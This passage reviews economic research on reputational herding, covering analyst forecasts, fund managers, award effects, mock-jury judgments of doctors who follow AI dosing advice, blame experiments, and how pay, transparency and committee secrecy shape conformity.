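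### Do analysts herd at all?

Comparing juniors with seniors can show who is closer to the consensus, but not whether anyone is closer than they should be. Testing that requires knowing what an honest forecast would have been. In *Who herds?* (2006), Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati found a way to infer this from forecast errors.

Suppose the consensus is $1.00 a share and an analyst's honest best estimate is $1.20, with a typical error of 20 cents. If the analyst publishes $1.20, actual earnings should be higher half the time and lower half the time. If the analyst shades the forecast towards the consensus and publishes $1.10, the forecast would be too high 31% of the time. If the analyst exaggerates and publishes $1.30, it would be too high 69% of the time.

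The test therefore asks how often a forecast overshoots, meaning that it is above the consensus and turns out too high, or below the consensus and turns out too low. The researchers calculate the two rates separately and take their average:

- about 50% if analysts publish their honest estimates
- less than 50% if they herd
- more than 50% if they anti-herd

This solves the problem of shared news. If ten analysts read the same announcement and report honestly, their forecasts will be close together, but each will still be too high about as often as too low. Averaging the two rates also deals with general optimism and unexpected recessions, both of which make high forecasts overshoot more often and low forecasts undershoot less often.

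Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati found that analysts anti-herd. Their forecasts typically went too far from the consensus in the direction of their private information.

This can be reconciled with the studies of inexperienced analysts if juniors exaggerate their differences from the consensus less than seniors do. Suppose an honest forecast would be 20 cents from the consensus, but seniors publish one 35 cents away and juniors publish one 25 cents away. The juniors are closer to the consensus, as Hong and colleagues found, yet both groups exaggerate. The apparent herding among juniors would then be a milder form of anti-herding, and an employer who punished boldness would be discouraging exaggeration rather than independent thought.

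The overshooting test does not identify analysts' motives. They may exaggerate to look able, as in Effinger and Polborn's model, or because they overrate their own information. The test also measures only average behavior, so some analysts may herd while most do the opposite.

Evidence from analysts' recommendations to buy or sell a share points the other way. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation was further from the consensus. They infer that investors know analysts tend to herd. If analysts need a strong reason to depart from the consensus, a recommendation that does so gives investors more information. However, a recommendation that moves towards the consensus repeats what other analysts have already said, so investors might react less to it even if nobody herded.

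Forecasts and recommendations may also create different incentives. A forecast can be bolder by two cents or by ten, and the company's results will soon show how accurate it was. A recommendation has only a few possible values, and it's harder to say when one was wrong. Findings also differ on which analysts follow the crowd. Jegadeesh and Kim found that analysts at larger brokerage houses were more likely to herd in their recommendations, while Clement and Tse found that they were more likely to make bold forecasts.

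### Do followers have less skill?

If people who know they are less able copy more, the copiers should get worse results. Jiang and Verardo tested this with 2,255 American share funds between 1990 and 2009. Each quarter, they ranked the funds by how much each had tended to follow institutional investors' past trades, giving more weight to recent quarters. They allowed for company size, past returns and the ratio of book value to market value, since funds with the same investment style buy similar shares without copying.

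The 10% of funds that followed the crowd most earned 2.28% a year less than the 10% that followed it least. After adjusting for several kinds of risk, the gap was between 1.68% and 2.52%, and it lasted for up to two years.

A fund that copies others buys after they have pushed up the price, so it could do badly even if its manager were skilled. To check this, Jiang and Verardo looked at shares that institutions were not trading heavily. The shares on which the most independent funds had bet heavily still outperformed those held mainly by the followers by 0.38% a month, after adjusting for risk. The independent funds' trades also predicted what other institutions would buy over the following quarter and year, while the followers' trades did not.

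Jiang and Verardo call the independent funds "antiherding" because they tend to trade against the crowd's earlier decisions. But those trades do well, so the managers may be well informed and departing from the crowd no more than their information justifies. That would not be anti-herding in the sense that Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati found among analysts.

The link between herding and skill is hard to reconcile with Scharfstein and Stein's basic model, in which managers don't know their own ability, so able and less able managers copy equally often. The link fits models in which managers have some idea of their ability, such as Trueman's or Avery and Chevalier's. It also fits informational herding, because a manager with poor information should learn from others whether or not anyone is judging the manager's ability.

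Jiang and Verardo tried to separate these explanations by comparing managers with different levels of experience, since worry about reputation should be strongest early in a career. Among the least experienced managers, those who followed the crowd most earned 0.18% a month less, after adjusting for risk, than those who followed it least. Among the most experienced, the gap was 0.10%. That smaller gap could have been due to chance, and so could the difference between the two gaps. The contrast was clearer when they measured experience as time in charge of the current fund, with a gap of 0.22% for the newest managers and 0.04% for the longest-serving.

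The termination figures show that inexperienced managers who go against the crowd are more likely to disappear from the data, yet these managers later perform better. This is puzzling because an evaluator who applied Bayes' rule correctly should think more highly of them. Either fund companies are getting rid of some of their best young managers, or many of those managers are leaving for better jobs. The funds' customers don't seem to notice the difference, since Jiang and Verardo found no statistically significant tendency for investors to move money away from funds that follow the crowd.

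### What an award changes

People with good reputations differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of reputation. Comparing two similar people when only one has won an award comes closer to isolating it. Each October, the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks the stock analysts in each industry by the votes of investors who use their research. The top three are called all-stars, and the fourth is a runner-up.

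Jung, Lu and Wu (2019), in *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?*, compared analysts who finished third and fourth between 2001 and 2014, on either side of the cut-off for becoming an all-star. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. Third and fourth place were typically only about 1.3 points apart, while winners often scored 20 or more. Analysts don't know their scores or the cut-off in advance, so luck largely determines which of two close competitors becomes an all-star. The year before, the two groups' forecasts were about equally bold, accurate and frequent.

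After the ranking, the all-stars scored 18 to 24 points higher than the runners-up on a boldness scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the forecast furthest from the consensus. This supports the idea that people with a good reputation don't need to copy. The all-stars had little reason to become more confident in their own information, because a narrow win is almost no evidence of greater ability.

However, the effect seems too large for a difference of one place in a ranking, at between 70% and 95% of the normal variation among these analysts. The estimates are also imprecise, and the lowest is compatible with anything from 1 to 35 points. Another result from the same comparison is even harder to believe. For a revision of a given size, share prices responded more than ten times as strongly to a third-place analyst as to a runner-up with almost the same number of votes.

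In the closest comparisons, the all-stars' typical error after the award was about 11 cents a share larger than that of the runners-up, although the full sample shows no clear difference. The all-stars' forecasts were also about 17 cents more optimistic. This is a further problem for the herding explanation, because their forecasts should have improved if they had been hiding their real views before the award and could now publish them. Jung and colleagues interpret the results as analysts using their new influence to promote shares, which seems more likely than an end to herding.

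The published version emphasizes this explanation even more. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that all-stars made more optimistic forecasts and recommendations than runners-up, got higher priority on companies' earnings calls and had better careers afterwards. The paper's summary does not mention boldness. It concludes that winning a major award probably makes finance professionals "more, rather than less, strategic".

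Yan tests the copying motive more directly in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (*Strategy Science*, December 2025), a study of awards that began in the dissertation. Yan describes analysts who herd to avoid being "uniquely wrong", even when they know that this makes them less likely to be right. The paper compares how award winners and runners-up of similar ability changed their behaviour after the award. Subtracting the runners-up's change from the winners' removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a turbulent market that made all analysts bolder that year. Yan found that the winners herded less after the award.

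But an award may also make winners more confident in their own signals, as Yan's model assumes. That confidence would reduce copying even among winners who had copied only to learn from their peers. So a fall in herding after an award doesn't prove that the earlier herding was reputational.

Yan's prediction about correlated information helps separate the two motives for copying. When analysts have nearly the same information, they can learn little from each other's forecasts, so those who copy to learn should copy less, while those who fear being wrong alone should copy more. Yan reports that the overall results are consistent with reputational herding. But analysts with similar information will make similar forecasts even without copying, so it is especially important for a test of this prediction to separate imitation from agreement.

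An earlier study, John Graham's *Herding among investment newsletters* (1999), reached the opposite conclusion about reputation. Graham tested whether newsletters that advise readers how much of their money to put in shares followed the recommendations of Value Line, a widely read investment service. A newsletter was more likely to follow Value Line if its author had a good reputation. Graham also found that copying was more likely when ability was low and, like Yan, when information was highly correlated.

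The two findings can be reconciled in principle. In the Scharfstein–Stein example, open disagreement hurt B most when B's reputation was middling. People should therefore become more cautious as their reputations rise from poor to middling, and bolder as they rise from middling to excellent. Award-winning analysts are near the top of their profession, while newsletter authors with good reputations may have been closer to the middle. Graham also compared authors who had different reputations, whereas Yan followed analysts whose reputations had just improved. Authors with established reputations may, for example, have copied more because their readers preferred conventional advice, rather than because their reputations had improved.

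### Shared blame or the wish to look able

Some of the models' predictions hold in several settings, while others depend on the decision-maker and the type of decision.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced people stay closer to their peers | Hong and colleagues, Chevalier and Ellison, Lamont, Clement and Tse, Jiang and Verardo | Yin and Zhang: those who are behind become bolder |
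| Standing out puts a junior's job at risk | Hong and colleagues, Chevalier and Ellison, Jiang and Verardo | Hong and Kubik: analysts of any age gain from standing out as optimists |
| Less able people copy more | Graham, Clement and Tse, Jiang and Verardo | None of these studies |
| A better reputation makes people bolder | Jung and colleagues, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* | Graham |
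| People stay closer to the consensus than their information justifies | Jegadeesh and Kim, for recommendations | Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, for forecasts |

None of these findings isolates the sharing-the-blame effect. The penalty for bold forecasts comes closest as evidence of how evaluators treat analysts, but it is an average over forecasts that turned out well and badly. Employers who excuse shared mistakes should penalize a bold forecast much more when it is wrong than when it is right, whereas employers who simply distrust unusual forecasts should penalize it about as much either way.

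The usual measure of accuracy makes this hard to see. Hong and Kubik rate analysts by their accuracy relative to other analysts. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share after every analyst has forecast $1.20. They are all wrong by 20 cents, but each gets an average rating because the others made the same mistake. If another company also earned $1.00 and one analyst had forecast $1.20 while everyone else forecast $1.00, that analyst would get a very poor rating for an error of the same size.

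A better test would compare an analyst who was wrong alone with one who had a similar record but was wrong along with others. Even if the first analyst were more likely to be fired, the test wouldn't show why. Employers might believe that able analysts make the same mistakes, as Scharfstein and Stein assume, or they might use peers' results to allow for bad luck, as in relative performance evaluation. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would also need to know whether the analysts had seen the same information, which field data seldom include.

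## Experiments on copying and on blame

Field researchers rarely know what an analyst privately believed, but experimenters can control what participants know. They can also study the people who judge separately from the people who copy. This section starts with the judges, because copying protects people from blame only if evaluators are more lenient about an error that others made too.

### The same harm after different choices

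In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor as jurors might. Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI system to recommend drug doses. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as large. The doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient comes to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. About a third of them failed a comprehension check, but including their answers does not change the pattern of results.

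In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new samples of Americans and Germans, and with 248 German hospital doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use lay juries.

| The doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | Germans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
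|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Larger dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Larger dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI agreed. The AI's agreement raised it by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Among Americans in 2023, the two effects were only 0.29 and 0.42 points. Following convention therefore gives some protection, but less than an adviser's support does, and both effects vary a lot in size between studies.

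A doctor who accepts bad advice is wrong together with the AI, while one who rejects good advice is wrong alone, much like B after agreeing or disagreeing with A. If people excuse shared mistakes, that would explain why participants rated rejecting good advice lower. A simpler explanation is that the hospital relies on the system, so the system's advice is evidence that a treatment is suitable. A fair judge who considered only what the doctor knew beforehand would therefore also find it more reasonable to accept the advice. Other doctors' experience similarly supports the standard dose. Participants may also have seen a fivefold dose as dangerous rather than merely unusual.

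A version in which the patient recovers would help separate these explanations. If people excuse shared mistakes in particular, the doctor's choice should affect ratings much more when the patient is harmed than when the patient recovers.

The German doctors were more lenient overall and gave less credit for following convention. When the AI supported the doctor, they rated the larger dose as highly as the standard one. When it didn't, they rated the larger dose 0.48 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance in such a small sample. An expert may therefore gain less from following convention when fellow experts are the judges, although one story about one disease is weak evidence.

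### Why an unusual act attracts blame

Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, offer a psychological reason for blaming the unconventional that involves no inference about ability. They argue that people judge how normal an event is after it has happened, by comparing it with the alternatives it brings to mind. After a serious accident, for example, people imagine how the events leading up to it could have gone differently. The accident seems abnormal if they easily think of a better version, and inevitable if they don't.

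When an unusual decision turns out badly, people can easily imagine the usual one having been made instead. If a doctor gives a strange dose and the patient suffers, for example, they can picture the usual dose and a healthy patient. It is harder to think of what the doctor should have done differently when the usual dose causes the harm.

The best-known demonstration involves two drivers, Mr Jones, who almost never picks up hitchhikers, and Mr Smith, who often does. Each gives a man a lift and is robbed. *Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020) reports that 88% of participants expected Jones to be more upset, although both men had made the same decision with the same result. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (Kutscher and Feldman, 2018) replicated the experiment.

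Fillon and colleagues combined 48 studies of this kind. In the 35 experiments where each participant read only one version of a story, reactions to the exceptional act were on average 0.60 standard deviations stronger. This means the average reader of the exceptional version reacted more strongly than roughly 73% of those who read the routine one. Asking people to compare two characters side by side, as in the hitchhiker question, produced an effect about three times as large, partly because the comparison draws attention to the difference.

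These studies are weaker evidence about managers than they first appear. Jones departs from his own habit, not from what other drivers do, and Fillon and colleagues treat the two as distinct kinds of normality that need not go together. Many of the studies also measure how much regret or self-blame participants imagine a character feels, not how much they blame that character. Some do measure punishment, but not of the person who acted unusually. Participants recommended harsher sentences for a criminal when the *victim* had departed from routine, even though the criminal's behaviour was the same. Unusual circumstances seem to make harm feel worse, and people may then punish whoever is responsible more harshly. If so, a manager responsible for an unconventional failure would also be punished more harshly, but these experiments don't test that.

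Norm theory and the Scharfstein–Stein model also differ on when following convention should protect someone from blame. In the model, this depends on whether able people tend to make the same mistakes, while norm theory requires only that the practice be so familiar that nobody readily imagines doing anything else.

### Does being judged make people copy?

Roider and Voskort tested this in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets* (2015) with 90 participants at the University of Heidelberg. Three investors choose in turn between two assets, one of which will be worth 10 points and the other nothing. Half of all investors are able and get signals that are right 90% of the time. The others' signals are right 50% of the time, and nobody knows which type they are. The signals are conditionally independent. Each investor sees the earlier choices, and an asset's price rises when others have bought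 it.

In the first round, participants earned only the value of their asset minus its price. In the second round, six of the 18 people in each session became employers. They saw what every investor had bought and which asset had succeeded, then bid for each investor's services. The highest bid became the investor's wage, and the winning employer received 20 points if the investor turned out to be able. An employer who thought an investor had a 50% chance of being able should have bid 10 points.

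Suppose the first two investors have bought asset A and the third has a signal in favour of B. If the first two followed their signals, A has a 70% chance of success, so it is worth 7 points on average. But it now costs 9.3 points, so buying it loses 2.3 points on average. B costs 3 points, exactly what it is worth on average, so an investor without an employer should buy B.

Wages change this calculation. If employers expect the third investor to copy, they learn nothing from a purchase of A and should bid 10 points whatever happens. They should bid 12.9 for an investor who bought B and was right, and 3.3 for one who bought B and was wrong, which gives an expected wage of 6.2. Copying therefore raises the expected wage by 3.8 points, more than the loss of 2.3.

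Wages did not increase copying. The 60 people who invested in both rounds went against their own signal to follow two predecessors in 48% of decisions when there were no employers and 42% when there were. Roider and Voskort conclude that people were simply imitating a trend, because copying lost money in the first round and nobody was judging them.

This is good evidence that people copy for reasons other than reputation, but weak evidence that reputation doesn't matter. Even in theory, copying in the second round gained only 1.5 points, worth 30 euro cents. That gain depended on the earlier investors following their own signals, but a fifth of second investors with a contrary signal copied the first. Roider and Voskort calculate that, given how investors and employers actually behaved, the third investor would have lost between 0.4 and 1.9 points by copying, and so had no reputational incentive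 to do it. The round with employers also always came second, so if people copied less with practice, this could have hidden a small effect of wages.

The employers' behaviour is at least as interesting. Their average bids for the third investor, in points, were:

| Third investor's choice | Asset succeeded | Asset failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as both predecessors | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Against both predecessors | 10.0 | 1.7 |

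Employers bid twice as much on average after a shared failure as after a lone one. They bid about three times as much after a lone success as after a shared failure, so they did not follow the worldly wisdom Keynes described, that it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. But individual bids varied widely. When Roider and Voskort compared shared failures with all other failures by a third investor, which brought an average bid of 2.4, the difference could have been due to chance.

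The signals were independent, so the employers had no reason to think that able investors make the same mistakes. But they could suspect that an investor who joined the others had ignored a correct signal, in which case the failure revealed less about ability. Given how often investors copied, employers should have bid 5.8 for a shared failure and 4.7 for other failures. They bid too little in both cases, but the gap between their bids was about right.

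### Safe predictions and how people judge them

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested a simpler situation in which participants had no peers to copy. They could conform only to what everyone already expected, as in the probability channel that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe.

The experiment used balls with a coloured shell around a hidden core. Half the time, the ball came from an informative urn, where the shell and core always matched. Otherwise it came from an urn where the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. A reporter saw the shell and reported a colour. An evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the urn was informative. The reporter earned one euro multiplied by that estimate, so an estimate of 60% paid 60 cents. The evaluator earned more by being accurate.

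Everyone knew that blue cores were more common. They made up 60% of cores in some rounds and 80% in others. A reporter who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but one who saw an orange shell could either report orange or make the safer prediction, blue. The reporter chose between these two options before seeing the ball.

When 60% of cores are blue, an orange shell means that the core is probably orange too. If the evaluator believes the report, a reporter who has seen orange can expect an estimate of 44% by reporting orange and 22% by reporting blue. When 80% of cores are blue, the core is probably blue despite the orange shell, so the reporter can expect 29% by reporting orange and 38% by reporting blue. Honest reporting is therefore consistent with theory in the first case but not in the second.

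Experienced reporters hid an orange signal 51% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue, and 63% of the time when 80% were. Being judged seems to affect what people report, since they conformed more when the reward for conforming was greater. But the difference was modest, and about 41% of participants mostly hid the orange signal in both conditions. Another 30% were mostly honest in both, possibly because they disliked lying.

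When 60% of the cores were blue, reporters could have gained from honesty, yet they still planned to hide an orange signal about half the time, partly because they doubted the evaluators. When a computer that treated every report as honest replaced the evaluators, the share of honest plans rose from 49% to 66% in that condition and hardly changed in the other.

The human evaluators' average estimates show how they treated safe and unusual predictions. Before each report, the chance of an informative urn was 50%.

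| Report | With 60% blue cores | With 80% blue cores |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, and right | 54% | 56% |
| Blue, but wrong | 35% | 30% |
| Orange, and right | 59% | 59% |
| Orange, but wrong | 15% | 17% |

An unusual prediction was much more damaging than a safe one if it failed, and slightly more impressive if it succeeded. Bayes' rule justifies this ranking. A wrong orange report proves that the urn was uninformative, whereas a wrong blue report might come from someone who saw orange and hid it. The correct estimate after a wrong orange report was therefore zero. Most evaluators came close to this, but a minority with much higher estimates pulled up the average.

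Evaluators departed most clearly from Bayes' rule by judging safe predictions too harshly when they failed. Given how often reporters hid orange signals, a wrong blue report should have left a reporter's rating at 40% in the first condition and 44% in the second. Evaluators instead became harsher in the second condition. Meloso and colleagues show that this fits evaluators who take an accurate report as a sign of honesty and a wrong one as a sign of dishonesty. Such evaluators make conformity less attractive than it is in theory, but the safe report still paid better with 80% blue cores.

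### Defensive decisions at work

People make a defensive decision when they choose an option they consider worse for the organisation in order to protect themselves better against blame or other trouble. A typical example is hiring consultants to endorse a plan that management has already chosen, since the consultants can take the blame if it fails.

For *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They explained the idea of a defensive decision and asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Managers reported 2.5 on average, with 80% reporting at least one and 17% reporting five or more. Artinger and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which 93% of American doctors reported some form of defensive medicine, such as unnecessary scans.

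But few of the managers' examples resemble reputational herding. The largest group, 35%, concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates. One manager kept a senior employee who was harming the team, because moving him would have meant a confrontation. Another 19% involved pressure from superiors, as when a manager hired an internal applicant despite believing that an external one would do the job better. These managers were avoiding immediate trouble and may not have considered how an evaluator would later judge their ability. Most of them also did not consider legal consequences important.

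The figure of 2.5 is also rather uncertain. Artinger and colleagues consider it conservative, because managers may be reluctant to admit such decisions and those with the most to hide may not have passed the survey on to their staff. But the question began by stating that such decisions are frequent, which makes them easier to admit. A decision can also be partly defensive without being the worse option. Of the 386 managers who gave an example, 88 described something the researchers did not count as relevant to defensive decision-making, so some may have misunderstood the question.

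Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team responded to failures by looking for causes instead of culprits, with a moderate correlation of −0.31. A blaming team may make managers defensive, but managers who already feel threatened may also describe their team as quick to blame, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. The effect of seniority is also unclear, because the paper's text associates more experience with fewer defensive decisions and greater age with more, while its regression coefficients have the opposite signs.

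Self-reports provide evidence about motives that choices alone don't. When a participant in Heidelberg followed two predecessors, an observer couldn't tell whether that person was seeking protection or just thought the others were right. A manager who admits to knowingly choosing the worse option at least rules out the second explanation. The survey therefore makes it credible that people knowingly put their own protection first, but it can't show whether the rejected option really was better or whether anyone would have blamed the manager for choosing it.

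### Small stakes and real careers

Participants in Heidelberg earned about 14 euros on average, and reporters in the crystal-ball experiment earned about 36. A professional can lose a job, so the same motive should be stronger outside the laboratory. But a real evaluator, such as a board, can also ask to see the analysis behind a decision and follow a manager for years, while the evaluators in these experiments saw only choices and results. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people reason about blame than of how much copying to expect in any profession.

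The results suggest that evaluators with money at stake don't irrationally favour convention. Roider and Voskort's employers were about as lenient towards shared failures as the investors' behaviour justified, and Meloso and colleagues' evaluators judged conventional failures too harshly. The habit that norm theory describes may matter more for jurors or the public, who lose nothing by misjudging someone's ability. The medical experiments are consistent with this but don't establish it, since standard care and expert advice are also good reasons for a decision.

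None of these experiments tests the assumption behind the sharing-the-blame effect, that able people tend to be wrong together. A variant of the Heidelberg game could test it if employers saw the investors' signals as well as their choices, so that copying hid nothing. With the signals from the earlier Scharfstein–Stein example, if able investors always see the same signal, an investor whose signal was wrong should have a reputation of 46% when a peer's signal was also wrong and 13% when it was right. If the signals are independent, the investor's reputation should be 29% in both cases. Employers who penalised a lone error equally in both versions of the game would be acting out of habit.

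## How pay, disclosure and liability rules change the incentive

The evaluators in those experiments mostly judged people sensibly, given what they could see, so asking real evaluators to be fairer may do little to reduce copying. Firms and governments can instead change what evaluators see, or what managers gain and lose from the results.

### A share in the results

The managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model care only about reputation. Suppose B also gets a share *k* of the firm's profit or loss, and would pay *w* to raise their reputation from 0 to 100%. A good project earns *x*<sub>H</sub>, a bad one earns *x*<sub>L</sub> (a negative number), and B believes the project is good with probability μ. A has stayed out, but B has a good signal. If the evaluator takes B's decision at face value, B will invest when

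*k*[μ*x*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − μ)*x*<sub>L</sub>] ≥ *w*(*R*<sub>copy</sub> − *R*<sub>dissent</sub>)

The left side is B's share of the expected profit, and the right side is the money value of the reputation B expects to lose by disagreeing. In the notation of the 1990 model, *s*<sub>G</sub> is a good signal and *s*<sub>B</sub> a bad one, and θ̂ is B's reputation given A's signal, B's signal and the result:

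- *R*<sub>copy</sub> = μθ̂(*s*<sub>B</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub>, *x*<sub>H</sub>) + (1 − μ)θ̂(*s*<sub>B</sub>, *s*<sub>B</sub>, *x*<sub>L</sub>)
- *R*<sub>dissent</sub> = μθ̂(*s*<sub>B</sub>, *s*<sub>G</sub>, *x*<sub>H</sub>) + (1 − μ)θ̂(*s*<sub>B</sub>, *s*<sub>G</sub>, *x*<sub>L</sub>)

In the earlier example μ is one half, and dissenting leaves B's reputation 22 points lower than copying would. Suppose a good project earns $120 million and a bad one loses $100 million, so that investing earns $10 million on average, and B values each point of reputation at $10,000. B will then follow the good signal with a share of at least 2.2%. If everyone expects B to copy, copying leaves B's reputation at 50% rather than 56%, so the gap is only 17 points, and a share above 1.7% is enough to make B dissent occasionally.

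A profit share also gives B a reason to use A's information properly. When A has invested and B's signal is bad, the project is still worth $10 million on average, so B invests too, as the firm would want.

The drawback of a 2.2% share is the risk to B, who has an even chance of gaining $2.7 million or losing $2.2 million. Suppose B has savings of $5 million and would find losing half of them as painful as doubling them would be pleasant. With any share above 0.8%, B would stay out of the project even if B's reputation were not at stake. The most attractive share, about 0.4%, makes investing worth only $21,000 to B, or two points of reputation, so B would not disagree with A for any share of the profits.

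The firm could instead pay B a bonus for being right alone, without making B share the losses. B would follow a contrary signal if the bonus were worth at least 44 points of reputation, or $443,000. But if it exceeded about 140 points, or $1.4 million, B would oppose A even when both signals agreed, hoping to win the bonus by luck.

A bonus between those limits makes B follow B's own signal and ignore A's. Since the two signals are equally good, B's project still earns no more on average than if B had copied A. Managers who decide later benefit because B's decision now reveals B's signal, but they may work for other firms.

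### Seeing results and seeing decisions

Holmstrom showed in 1979 that an employer who can write detailed contracts never loses by learning more about an employee. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studies employees motivated by career concerns instead, and finds that they behave better when the employer sees the results of their decisions, but that letting the employer see the decisions themselves can lead them to conform.

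Prat's numerical example works well as a story about a fund manager who must bet on whether a share will rise or fall, both equally likely. Half of all managers are able. They always recognise a coming rise, but when the price is about to fall they can only guess. Less able managers guess every time, and nobody knows who is able. If clients see both the bet and the result, and believe that managers follow their signals, a manager's reputation becomes:

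| Manager's bet | Share rose | Share fell |
|---|---|---|
| On a rise | 67% | 50% |
| On a fall | 0% | 50% |

A manager earns no extra credit for betting on a fall if the share falls, but the bet is disastrous if the share rises, because an able manager would have seen the rise coming. So even managers who expect a fall will bet on a rise. They all end up making the same bet, which is right half the time, and clients learn nothing from it about managers' ability.

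Now suppose clients see only whether the manager made money. Reputation rises to 60% after a profit and drops to 40% after a loss, so the manager wants to be right and follows the signal. The manager is right 62.5% of the time, and clients learn something about the manager's ability.

Hiding the bets helps only because one signal is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able managers mistook a coming fall for a rise no more than a quarter of the time, they would bet honestly even if clients could see their bets. Clients would then benefit from seeing the bets, because they could better judge who is able.

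The manager in Prat's model has no peers and conforms to what people expect of an able person. In the Scharfstein–Stein example, neither signal is better evidence of ability, so the harm comes from comparing B with A. If a board ignored A and judged B only on whether B was right, B would expect the same reputation from investing as from staying out when the two signals disagreed. Even a tiny profit share would then make B do what the firm wants.

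Such a promise would be hard to keep, because once the project is over, the board could learn more about B by looking at A's decision. Prat describes the same conflict, in which employers gain most from seeing a decision afterwards in the cases where they should commit in advance not to look. A board that ignored peers also could not allow for shared bad luck.

Disclosing decisions does less harm when the results are likely to come out too. Suppose able managers mistake a coming fall for a rise 20% of the time. Clients who see the bets but never the results would put the chance that a manager is able at 55% if he bets on a rise and 44% if he bets on a fall, so every manager would bet on a rise. Managers would bet on what they actually expect only if clients learned the result at least 66% of the time, because only the fear of being seen to be wrong deters them from conforming.

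Prat concludes that organisations should not reveal a decision before people can observe its consequences. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to see documents about a public decision until the government has carried it out. The US Supreme Court similarly justified official secrecy in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), writing that people who expect publication "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". By contrast, laws that require AI developers to publish their safety policies can make decisions visible long before anyone can judge the results.

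Evidence for the theory is indirect. Prat cites a 1992 study by Lakonishok and colleagues, in which American pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds. Pension fund clients question managers about their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The finding fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

### Committees that close ranks

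If a committee announces only its joint decision, outsiders cannot tell who favoured what. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, show that members who care about their reputations will want this secrecy, and that the secrecy itself affects what they decide.

In the basic model, two members exchange views at the same time, so neither can copy the other. Able members see whether a project is good, and the others guess. The project loses money on average, and adopting it is worthwhile only if both members think it is good. The public sees the decision but not how good the project was.

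Adoption tells the public that the members agreed, whereas rejection may follow either agreement or disagreement. Able members always agree, so adoption looks better. If half of all experts are able, each member's reputation rises to 60% after adoption and falls to 45% after rejection. Members with mixed views are therefore tempted to adopt a project that they expect to lose money. Visser and Swank show that a member will resist only if

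weight on reputation ≤ expected loss / (reputation after adoption − reputation after rejection)

A member who cares about the project as much as the public does and expects it to lose $100,000 will reject it only if they value a point of reputation at less than about $6,900. Career concerns here push members towards the *unconventional* choice, because the public knows that a committee makes that choice only when its members strongly agree.

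A unanimity rule can help because it lets the member who cares least about reputation block a bad project. But the other member may then exaggerate the good news to win that member's vote. Unanimity could also paralyse a committee whose members disagree from the start about a project's value, because the most sceptical member would decide every outcome.

After the decision, members have a reason to hide disagreement, because it would show that at least one of them lacks ability. Visser and Swank mention that only 8% of votes on policy directives in the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 1966 and 1996 were dissents. The low rate fits their account, although members may also have persuaded one another.

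Publishing a committee's discussions may not reveal its members' disagreements. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that if a committee has to release word-for-word transcripts, its members will settle their differences beforehand in private meetings, so the transcripts would show only their agreement.

In a laboratory experiment, Renes and Visser (2018) found limited evidence that members consciously formed a united front. When members could not use statements to influence how others assessed them, they made worse decisions and the assessments became less accurate overall. Perhaps members who can't talk up their own ability use the decision to look good instead.

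### When nobody sees the alternative

Judging people by results works only if someone eventually learns what the right decision was. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, study committees where nobody ever learns this, so members' reputations must rest on something else. Precautions often create the same problem. If a factory installs a second safety valve and has no accident, nobody knows whether it would have had one without the valve.

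Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, model a technical adviser who warns that a project may need more than the usual resources. If the project team uses the standard method anyway, the result shows whether the warning was right. If the team spends more, the project succeeds whether or not the warning was right, so the result usually doesn't test the adviser's judgement.

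The adviser cares about the project but dislikes uncertainty about their own reputation, which is the probability that they are able. In the paper's example, able advisers' warnings are right 75% of the time and less able advisers' warnings 60% of the time. A team ignores the first warning and fails, which raises the adviser's reputation from 31% to 36%. The adviser then withholds the next project, so the incoming team never learns the standard method by watching others use it. That method now costs the team slightly more, enough to make it choose the intensive method. The adviser resumes giving warnings, and only about one project in a hundred produces evidence about the adviser's accuracy. A less able adviser can expect their reputation to be safe for 500 projects.

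Lashkery and Lukyanov prove that this can happen, but not that it is common. The adviser in their model has no peers to copy and controls which projects go ahead. In their example, the adviser would not withhold the project if the team kept its knowledge of the standard method, so a firm might benefit from keeping its staff practised in standard methods.

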